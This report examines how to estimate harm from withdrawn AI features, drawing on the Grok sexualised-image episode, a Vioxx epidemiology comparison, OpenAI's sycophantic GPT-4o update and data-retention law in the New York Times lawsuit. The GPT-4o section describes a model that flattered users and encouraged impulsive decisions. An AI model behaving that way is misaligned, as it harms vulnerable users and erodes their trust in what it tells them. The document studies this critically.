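Posts on X revealed some of the requests and who made them. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 accounts, so the activity in that sample was spread across many users. In one case, teenagers posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests such as "depict me as a ballerina", and men in the comments then asked Grok for sexual versions.

CIR's *Grok'd* describes 1,625 abusive requests that investigators collected on 7 January. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and nearly all of those were sexualised. The figures give some information about who was targeted, but they can't be used to estimate how common the abuse was because the investigators collected only abusive requests.

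Prompts and pictures stayed private in Grok's app and on its website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, said people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. Outsiders can find such cases when someone shares a picture elsewhere, but they don't know how many pictures were made in total, so they can't calculate what share these cases represent. Their samples would also miss any image that X deleted before they collected it.

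None of the estimates gives the number of people shown. On Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos, university researchers counted 43,000 videos showing 3,800 people. To count the people in Grok's images, someone would have to match faces across millions of them, and a private person who appears in only one image would still be hard to identify.

X has made outside counting difficult. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, an account from the research group AlgorithmWatch, X blocked research into sexualised images on its platform. It refused the group's requests for data under EU law. In 2023 Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its collection of data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Center is therefore not a neutral party, but the newspaper's separate count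 makes it hard to dismiss the scale of the Center's estimate as a campaigner's exaggeration.

### What X and xAI have said

Neither company has publicly disputed the calculation in detail. They did not answer Conger and colleagues, and xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to the news agency AFP, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) noted that by July xAI was suing a user over such material while being sued over it too.

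Robins-Early (2026) reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* that Musk has denied being aware that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images". Even if his denial is true, it doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000, which includes children in underwear and swimwear.

xAI gave the nearest thing to an official figure in April 2026, in a reply to Chuck Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's judiciary committee. Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that the company had sent over 135,000 reports to the CyberTipline in 2025 and over 127,000 so far in 2026. US companies use the CyberTipline to report suspected child sexual exploitation to a national clearing house.

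So the daily rate had roughly tripled, from 370 to more than 1,100. More abuse, better detection or more users could explain the rise. The letter doesn't break the reports down by product or separate finished images from uploads and attempts, so the reports can't be used to check the 23,000 figure.

The letter does show that xAI preserves the data behind these reports for 12 months, including names, contact details, network addresses and session data where it has them. For reports made in January 2026, that period ends in January 2027, unless a court or an investigator requires xAI to keep the data longer.

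### What regulators have asked for

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open. By then, X had filed three annual risk reports under the act, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week of 3 December.

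Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case on 14 October. Jess Asato, a member of parliament, has separately asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

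California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a demand to stop. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X under EU privacy law, opened its own inquiry in February.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), 35 US attorneys general also wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent Grok from making non-consensual intimate images, remove existing ones, and suspend and report the users responsible. To do the last two fully, xAI would have to search for the images and users, which would also let it count them.

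Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, gave investors a financial estimate in its filing to go public, putting the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

### Still online after the restrictions

Restricting the feature stopped Grok's X account from making many new images but did not remove the old ones. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children (29%) in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still reachable. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* also reported this finding. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, so about 6,700 such images (interval 4,500 to 9,600) were still available a day after X added its last restrictions. People could still view and copy them, so the harm did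 not end with the exposure window.

On Grok's own website, images lasted much longer. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician there, Clubic reported. They disappeared soon after journalists asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (September 2026) cites a report from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that found Grok was still generating banned content.

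Such findings show that the capability survived, but they can't be used to estimate how often people used it, because the investigators went looking for examples. The best before-and-after comparison comes from AI Forensics, which found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X added its technical restrictions only on 14 January, so most of that fall probably came from limiting the feature to paying users and from earlier, unannounced changes. There is no equivalent figure for the app or the website, where the more explicit images were.

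## From a count of uses to an amount of harm

Even an exact count of Grok's sexualised pictures would not show how much harm they did, since many pictures hurt nobody and a single picture can hurt several people. Some harm comes long after the withdrawal, such as when a blackmailer finds an old copy. Some would have happened anyway, because the user would have found another tool.

A rough estimate of harm multiplies four numbers:

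harm = number of harmful uses × share that led to injury × average severity × share that would not have happened otherwise

If one use can injure several people, the second number is the average number of injuries per use, which can be above one. The last number is the *counterfactual* share, the part of the harm that would not have happened if the capability had never existed.

### Four uncertain numbers

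Suppose a developer withdraws a voice-cloning feature because fraudsters used it to imitate people's relatives and ask for money. Each imitation counts as a harmful use, each victim who pays counts as an injury, and severity is the amount the victim loses.

| Factor | Best guess | Range | Total loss if only this factor varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | 10,000 | 8,000–12,500 | $256,000–$400,000 |
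| Share that led to a payment | 4% | 1%–16% | $80,000–$1.28 million |
| Average loss | $2,000 | $1,000–$4,000 | $160,000–$640,000 |
| Share that would not have happened otherwise | 40% | 20%–80% | $160,000–$640,000 |

Multiplying the four best guesses gives a total of $320,000. Multiplying the lowest values gives $16,000 and multiplying the highest gives $6.4 million, but the four numbers are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If each range is a 95% interval, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the four estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the total runs from about $58,000 to $1.8 million, a 31-fold range.

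Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the share of uses that led to a payment, so the developer would learn more from contacting the people targeted than from another lookback scan. If it counted the harmful uses exactly, the range would still be 30-fold. If it contacted enough of the people targeted to narrow the share who paid to between 2% and 8%, the range would shrink to 12-fold.

Average severity is hard to measure when a few victims lose far more than the rest. If one victim in 100 loses $100,000 and the others lose $1,000 each, the average is about $2,000. But a survey of 50 victims has a 60% chance of including none of the heavy losers, in which case its average would be $1,000. Non-financial injuries also require judgments that more data can't settle, such as how many weeks of distress are as bad as a hospital stay.

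Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer if the factors are related. Professional fraudsters probably take more money than amateurs and switch tools more easily. Suppose half the victims lose $3,500 each to professionals, and 10% of those frauds depended on the feature. The other half lose $500 each to amateurs, and 70% of those frauds depended on it. The averages are still $2,000 and 40%, which gives $800 of avoidable loss per victim, but the correct figure is $350.

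The counterfactual share also depends on which alternatives are assumed to remain available. If five companies offer similar voice-cloning tools and fraudsters can easily switch between them, each company can calculate that its own tool added almost no harm, even if none of the frauds would have happened if all five had been unavailable. This calculation is useful for predicting the effect of withdrawing one tool, but it is a poor way to assign responsibility.

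### How many heart attacks did Vioxx cause?

Drug safety researchers face the same problem, because people who take no painkillers also have heart attacks. In September 2004, the drug company Merck withdrew rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx. Four months later, a Lancet study led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

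Such estimates rest on the *relative risk*, which is the rate of illness among users divided by the rate among comparable people who don't use the drug:

excess cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

The share of users' cases attributable to the drug is (relative risk − 1) / relative risk. At a relative risk of 2, half of the heart attacks among users would have happened without the drug. Researchers can therefore estimate how many heart attacks the drug caused, but they can't identify which users it harmed.

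Graham's team used the records of Kaiser Permanente, which provides medical care to more than 6 million people in California. They followed 1.39 million patients who had taken rofecoxib or another anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001, and identified 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. They matched each case with up to four patients of the same age, sex and region who were still at risk on the date of the event, and compared which drugs the two groups were taking. This design is called a *nested case–control study* because the cases and controls come from a larger group that researchers follow over time.

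Patients on rofecoxib had 1.59 times the risk of patients on celecoxib, a rival drug (95% interval 1.10 to 2.32). At doses above 25 mg a day, they had 3.58 times the risk (1.27 to 10.11). Compared with patients whose last supply of any such painkiller had run out more than 60 days earlier, patients on rofecoxib had 1.34 times the risk (0.98 to 1.82), an interval that just includes no added risk.

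For the national total, however, the team used higher relative risks, 2 for standard doses and 5 for high doses, from two of Merck's randomised trials. It applied these to 106.7 million US prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses, and to background rates of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year. The range of 88,000 to 140,000 therefore reflects only uncertainty about the background rate.

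The choice of relative risk matters more. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a later analysis of UK records, put the relative risk of major cardiovascular events at only 1.18. The first row below is the published estimate, and the other rows apply different relative risks to the same prescriptions and background rates.

| Source of the relative risks | Standard dose | High dose | Excess US cases |
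|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's trials | 2 | 5 | 88,000–140,000 |
| Californian patients, compared with celecoxib | 1.47 | 3.58 | 48,000–77,000 |
| Californian patients, compared with past users | 1.23 | 3.00 | 31,000–50,000 |
| UK patients, compared with past users | 1.18 | 1.18 | 10,000–16,000 |

The UK row is only a rough comparison because that study counted a wider set of illnesses. But the estimated total still varies about fourteenfold, even though researchers knew the number of prescriptions well.

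The study was controversial from the start. *FDAnews' Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study* calls it the main impetus for the debate over such drugs' safety, and HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005) called Graham a longstanding critic of Vioxx. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reports that the team changed its figures before publication to apply the entry criteria correctly. The Californian result for high doses, compared with past users, came from only 10 cases and 8 controls. The records lacked data on smoking and aspirin use, although a telephone survey of 817 patients found no large differences between users of the different drugs.

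It is harder to know what patients would have taken instead. Merck's trials compared standard doses with a placebo and high doses with naproxen, another painkiller. A patient with painful arthritis would probably not have gone untreated. Varas-Lorenzo, Riera-Guardia and colleagues (2013), in *Myocardial infarction and individual nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs meta-analysis of observational studies*, put naproxen's relative risk at 1.06, the lowest of the painkillers they compared. But *Risk of acute myocardial infarction during use of individual NSAIDs*, which covers 8.5 million new users, ranked ketorolac, indometacin and etoricoxib as riskier than rofecoxib and found only slight differences between the drugs. Taking rofecoxib added a lot of risk for patients who would otherwise have taken naproxen, but perhaps none for those who would have taken indometacin.

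### The records an AI developer lacks

Graham's team could make its estimate because Kaiser Permanente kept prescriptions and hospital admissions for the same people. An AI developer has only some of the equivalent records.

| What the drug researchers had | The AI developer's equivalent |
|---|---|
| Each patient's prescriptions and doses | Account logs, until the service deletes them |
| Each patient's hospital admissions and cause of death | None |
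| Age, sex, earlier illnesses and other drugs | A few account details and whatever users mention |
| National prescription totals | Traffic counters |
| Randomised trials | A/B tests, which rarely measure health |

Linked records can reveal a problem early. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that pooled European databases showed a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the withdrawal. In the UK records, the association became statistically significant only after the drug had been sold for three years.

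An AI developer could better estimate the harm by asking a random sample of users to let researchers link their accounts to their medical records. People who were ashamed of what they had asked for, or whose illness made them suspicious, would be less likely to agree, so the sample could miss some of the worst cases.

### Withdrawal as a natural experiment

The withdrawal can provide some of the missing evidence. If the capability caused harm, that harm should decrease after the withdrawal, starting with the people who lost access first. Researchers call this a *natural experiment* because events have divided people into groups much as an experimenter would.

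Suppose complaints about cloned voices fall from 50 to 20 per million residents a month in a country that loses the feature, and from 40 to 30 in a country that keeps it. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the withdrawal with the whole fall of 30. But complaints also fell by 10 where the feature stayed on, perhaps because banks had warned their customers. Subtracting that leaves 20, the *difference-in-differences* estimate:

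effect = change where the capability went − change where it stayed

This estimate is correct if complaints would have moved in parallel in the two countries without the withdrawal, which researchers can partly check by comparing complaints in earlier months. It also requires that victims remain equally likely to complain and that the withdrawal doesn't affect the country that keeps the feature. If fraudsters in the first country have been calling victims in the second, complaints fall in both, so the estimate is too low.

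A developer can also compare users who lost the feature on different days because their apps updated at different times. It should not keep a harmful feature on for some users just to get a cleaner comparison.

Publicity can violate the assumptions in either direction. A scandal prompts people to report old harm, so complaints may rise just as the harm stops. It may also frighten off users in both countries. If fraudsters switch to another voice cloner, the estimate correctly shows that the withdrawal achieved little, but understates how many frauds they had committed with the withdrawn feature.

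The amount of use may change at the same time. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who used chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. With that much growth, a repair that cut the harm per user by a third would leave total harm almost unchanged.

The result can also depend on the comparison group. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of companion chatbots with several control groups on Reddit. After they took up the chatbots, the companion users posted significantly more than the users in one control group, but not significantly more than those in another.

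OpenAI's removal of its model GPT-4o shows several of these problems together. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after an outcry, and announced in early 2026 that API access would end that February. The people who kept the model were therefore paying users, probably including many of those most attached to it. The removal also caused distress, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one Japanese user who cried all morning. A rise in distress in the month of the removal could come from the loss of GPT-4o, and would be little evidence of whether using it had been harmful.

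### Harm without an event

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is even harder to assess, because nobody can identify when the harm occurred. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

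Any harm from flattering replies builds up over weeks of conversation, and the user may enjoy every message, so the number of such replies would be a poor measure of the harm even if OpenAI had counted them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but gave no estimate of how many the update had affected.

Before the release, OpenAI checked the model's abilities and safety and ran an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people preferred, and how they used the service. It had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test liked it. People tend to like flattery, so the ratings favoured the behaviour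 that OpenAI later withdrew.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, reported that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. This count is a minimum and is not limited to the April update.

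The exposure window is also much less clear than the dates suggest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If so, the behaviour lasted for months, although the update itself was live for about five days. Comparing users before and after the rollback would show only how much worse the April version was than the March one.

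The A/B test could have provided a better comparison, since only some users had the new version. Suppose 0.07% of users on the old version showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and the new version raised that to 0.10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, OpenAI would have needed about 150,000 users in each group, assuming random assignment and perfect labels. Each group would have been 0.03% of its weekly users at the time. If OpenAI still has the conversations and a record of who had which version, it could make this comparison now without exposing anyone to the update again. But a short test would miss harm that takes months to develop.

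### Half a million users a week

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains OpenAI's first published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, the company's figure at the time.

| Possible signs of | Users in a week | Messages | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
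| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's safety team got the estimates from a statistical sample of conversations after the company released GPT-5 in August. The company had written detailed definitions of each kind of distress and reviewed them with outside mental health experts. It warned that the estimates might change materially and that they relied on a detection system with some false positives.

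OpenAI did not publish the sample size, the system's error rates or a confidence interval. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 560,000 people with apparent signs of psychosis or mania would be false positives. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, but they were not judging whether users were ill.

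Even if the labels were perfect, the figures would include people whose distress ChatGPT did not cause. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The rofecoxib formula needs a background rate, which nobody knows for ChatGPT users. If 0.05% of the same users would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a week without a chatbot, the excess is 160,000 people, but if 0.07% would have, the excess is zero.

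Steven Adler, OpenAI's former product safety lead, objected that the company had published no rates from earlier months, Deepfake Watch reported. This is the most important gap for the April update, because the sample came from after August, when a less flattering model had become the default. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that the 0.07% figure doesn't separate psychosis from delusions associated with AI.

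OpenAI also said that the newest GPT-5 update had cut undesirable replies in such conversations by 65–80% compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The comparison with GPT-4o used difficult test conversations, in which clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model. These results show that the model's behaviour improved, but they don't measure how many people avoided harm because of it.

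### What researchers found in 2026

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February but gave no new rates of distress. It also reported that a court had combined several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

The best medical evidence comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Clinicians had recorded chatbot use that made psychosis worse in 28 of these patients, or 0.013%. The chatbot had mainly amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28, and appeared to have triggered new symptoms in three who were previously healthy.

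The consistency Bergson and colleagues see between their rate and OpenAI's figures means little. Their rate is the share of psychiatric patients with a recorded case over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users with possible signs in one week. Their rate is also probably too low, because it includes only patients whose clinicians asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer.

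Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the period, about 16 would have fallen after that date. The excess could come from the model, from the growing number of people using chatbots, or from clinicians who had read about "AI psychosis" and begun to ask about it. Bergson and colleagues rightly say their study can't establish the cause.

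Posts on ChatGPT's Reddit forum show a similar pattern. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement, such as attachment to a model or use for mental health support, began to rise in May 2024. This was long before the subject attracted public attention, so publicity probably didn't cause the rise. However, many of these posts describe comfort rather than harm.

Direct reports give more detail about the harm but don't show how common it is among users. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users, relatives and others. A new mental illness was suspected in 44.9% of them, and only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. People who had suffered no harm had little reason to respond, so these percentages don't apply to users in general.

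An informal survey tried to estimate how often chatbots push people into psychosis by asking 4,156 people about their friends and family. lennxa's *In search of AI psychosis* gives the result as between one person in 10,000 a year on a loose definition and one in 100,000 on a strict one. Among 800 million users, that would be 8,000 to 80,000 people a year, far below OpenAI's 560,000 a week. The two figures could both be roughly right, because OpenAI counted anyone who showed possible signs of psychosis. But the survey's respondents may not know about a friend's illness, or what caused it.

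Chat logs could help connect a person's illness with what the model told them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,000 messages from 19 people who had been through delusional spirals. GPT-5 still showed sycophancy in these logs, but there was too little data to tell whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o. For nine of the 19 people, the researchers could not identify which model had answered.

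## How privacy law and privacy promises limit logging

Chat logs can help to estimate harm only if the developer still has them when it switches a capability off. The developer has to decide much earlier how long to keep logs, when nobody knows which capability will prove harmful or what to search for. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how long any company that offers a service to people there can keep them. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, so a company's own promises often matter more.

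### What the GDPR requires of a chat log

The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Chat logs contain a lot of it, including data about people who have never used the service, such as a colleague in a photograph that a user uploaded.

Under *purpose limitation*, a company must name a specific purpose when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. If a developer stores chats only so that users can reread them, it has to argue that searching them for harmful uses is compatible with that purpose. The argument may well succeed, but a developer that named abuse investigations in its privacy notice from the start doesn't need to make it.

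*Data minimisation* limits a company to the data that its purpose requires. A developer needs only a yes-or-no field to count how many image requests included an uploaded photograph, but it needs at least a sample of the resulting pictures to judge whether they were sexual.

*Storage limitation* forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The regulation gives no number of days, so each company has to justify the period it chooses. If 95% of complaints about an image feature arrived within 90 days, that pattern would justify keeping image requests for 90 days, and probably a few weeks more to investigate the late complaints, but not for five years.

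A company also needs one of six *legal bases* for using personal data. Consent works badly for safety logs because users can withdraw it, and people who misuse a service have the most reason to do so. A developer would more likely rely on its *legitimate interests*. It must then show that the interest is real, that less data would not be enough, and that the interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as examples of such interests.

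The GDPR bans using data about health or sex life unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a legal claim. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Any large collection of chats contains such an item. The GDPR has no general exception for product safety, so chats about suicidal thoughts or sexual pictures of real people, which matter most for estimating harm, are also the hardest to justify keeping.

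People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, if EU or national law requires it to keep them, or if erasure would seriously impair statistical work that has proper safeguards. Otherwise, a user who made an illegal picture may be able to have the evidence deleted. A victim shown in the picture who needs the file for a legal claim can use the *right to restriction* to ask the company to lock it instead of deleting it, but only if they know the picture exists.

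### Does privacy law forbid such logs?

Companies often cite privacy when their records turn out to be short, as Google did when it had only two weeks of Google+ logs. Privacy law only partly supports this explanation. The GDPR lets a developer keep chats for a limited time to detect abuse, secure its service or defend a lawsuit it can reasonably expect, but not keep every chat in case it becomes useful one day. With a purpose that vague, nobody could work out which data are necessary or when to delete them.

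In April 2018, after a technical fault, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied customer data into a test database, and it did not delete the copy after fixing the fault. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database, which held data on about 322,000 people. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that copying the data to fix a fault could be compatible with the purpose for which Digi had collected it, but that keeping the copy longer than the repair required breached the storage limitation principle.

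Under the GDPR, a developer can normally justify keeping records only for a period suited to the kinds of abuse it already expects. Withdrawing a capability gives it a specific reason to keep the relevant records, and it can suspend their deletion while it investigates. The GDPR may therefore explain why a developer has no chats from two years before a withdrawal, but it is a poor excuse for letting the final month's chats expire afterwards. It also doesn't prevent developers from keeping totals that identify no one, because those are not personal data.

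### Laws that require records

The EU's AI Act requires limited logging. Under Article 12, *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

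These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties will rarely produce the records needed for a lookback scan, because a general chatbot or image editor is not normally high-risk and the "events" in Article 12 need not include the text of a conversation.

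US law is stricter about child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of apparent material of this kind on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. It must also preserve what it reported for a year, up from 90 days before 2024. xAI keeps such data for the same length of time. But the law doesn't require providers to look for the material, so a company that does less searching will have less to preserve.

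A lawsuit can require a company to preserve much more data. Once a US company can reasonably expect to be sued, it has to stop deleting relevant evidence, a duty known as a *litigation hold*. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if data is lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and it can't be restored or replaced, the court may order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company.

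### The chats OpenAI had to keep

The main test of these rules for AI chats is a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. Other publishers later sued too. They wanted chat logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Counting those reproductions is statistically the same problem as counting harmful uses, because the outputs are rare, private and scattered among billions of others, some of which the company has deleted.

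In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, declined to make OpenAI preserve everything but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said that it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" called for deletion.

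The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored. The order required OpenAI to keep European users' data but did not by itself provide a legal basis for doing so under the GDPR, which accepts a legal obligation as a basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law.

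OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under terms that both sides agreed to and the court approved in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. An estimate based on this archive would therefore leave out most European users.

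OpenAI describes the archive as user data from April to September 2025. The archive presumably begins before the order because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. If so, it may well include chats that users deleted in late April, while the sycophantic GPT-4o update was live. Those chats could be valuable evidence about the update, but OpenAI says it can use the archive only to meet legal obligations.

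### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to search older chats. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI compresses old chats and stores them offline, where only a little metadata, such as the date, is searchable. Its staff had to retrieve and decompress the sample before anyone could search it. A developer can therefore comply with a long retention period and still be unable to run a quick lookback scan.

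OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample. Its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identification numbers, but a chat about somebody's finances or immigration status is still private after these are removed. The company also noted that the court had protected The New York Times's own chat logs from disclosure. It proposed searching the sample for the publishers' text and handing over only the relevant chats. The publishers had estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample.

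Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million chats, and later explained that those without copied text were relevant to OpenAI's own defence. They are also useful statistically, because matches alone can't give a rate, and outsiders who receive only the matches can't check what the search missed. According to the National Law Review, three safeguards satisfied Wang on privacy: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the chats.

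The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs that predate its filter against reproducing articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

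The first version of the 20 million chats contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per chat. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. Heavy redaction can bias a count as well as obstruct it, because a search for a newspaper's name misses any mention that a program has blacked out.

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00012%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 15 to 36. At the same rate, ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies (roughly 8,000 to 18,000). It would then be fair both for OpenAI to call such copying extremely rare and for the publishers to say it happened thousands of times.

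By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found word-for-word copying at rates from 0.000002% of chats for The Intercept to 0.00011% for The New York Times and the Daily News group. The lowest rate would be less than half a chat in 20 million, so it must come from a larger set of chats. None of these rates include close paraphrases.

In a joint filing in July 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and continued to delete chats after the May 2025 order. They say these deletions removed more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample, and that OpenAI substituted others. They also allege that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified chats when it told the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million.

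OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). But the publishers' complaint has some basis, because Wang had already found that OpenAI's witness on the subject was not properly prepared for a deposition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

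The million substitutions probably made little difference to the count. Even if the missing chats had contained copies ten times as often as the rest, the sample would have held about 35 copies instead of 24. Chats deleted before anyone drew the sample could matter more, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely to delete the conversation. The public version of the publishers' motion redacts the share of all chats that OpenAI had deleted, so outsiders can't calculate the size of that effect.

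The request for sanctions was still pending on 4 September 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked for a ruling without a trial, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The court had not set a date for oral argument.

### What companies promise

Outside a lawsuit, how long a company keeps a chat depends mainly on its policy and the user's settings. The Google column below shows Google's policies as of 2025.

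| Kind of record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
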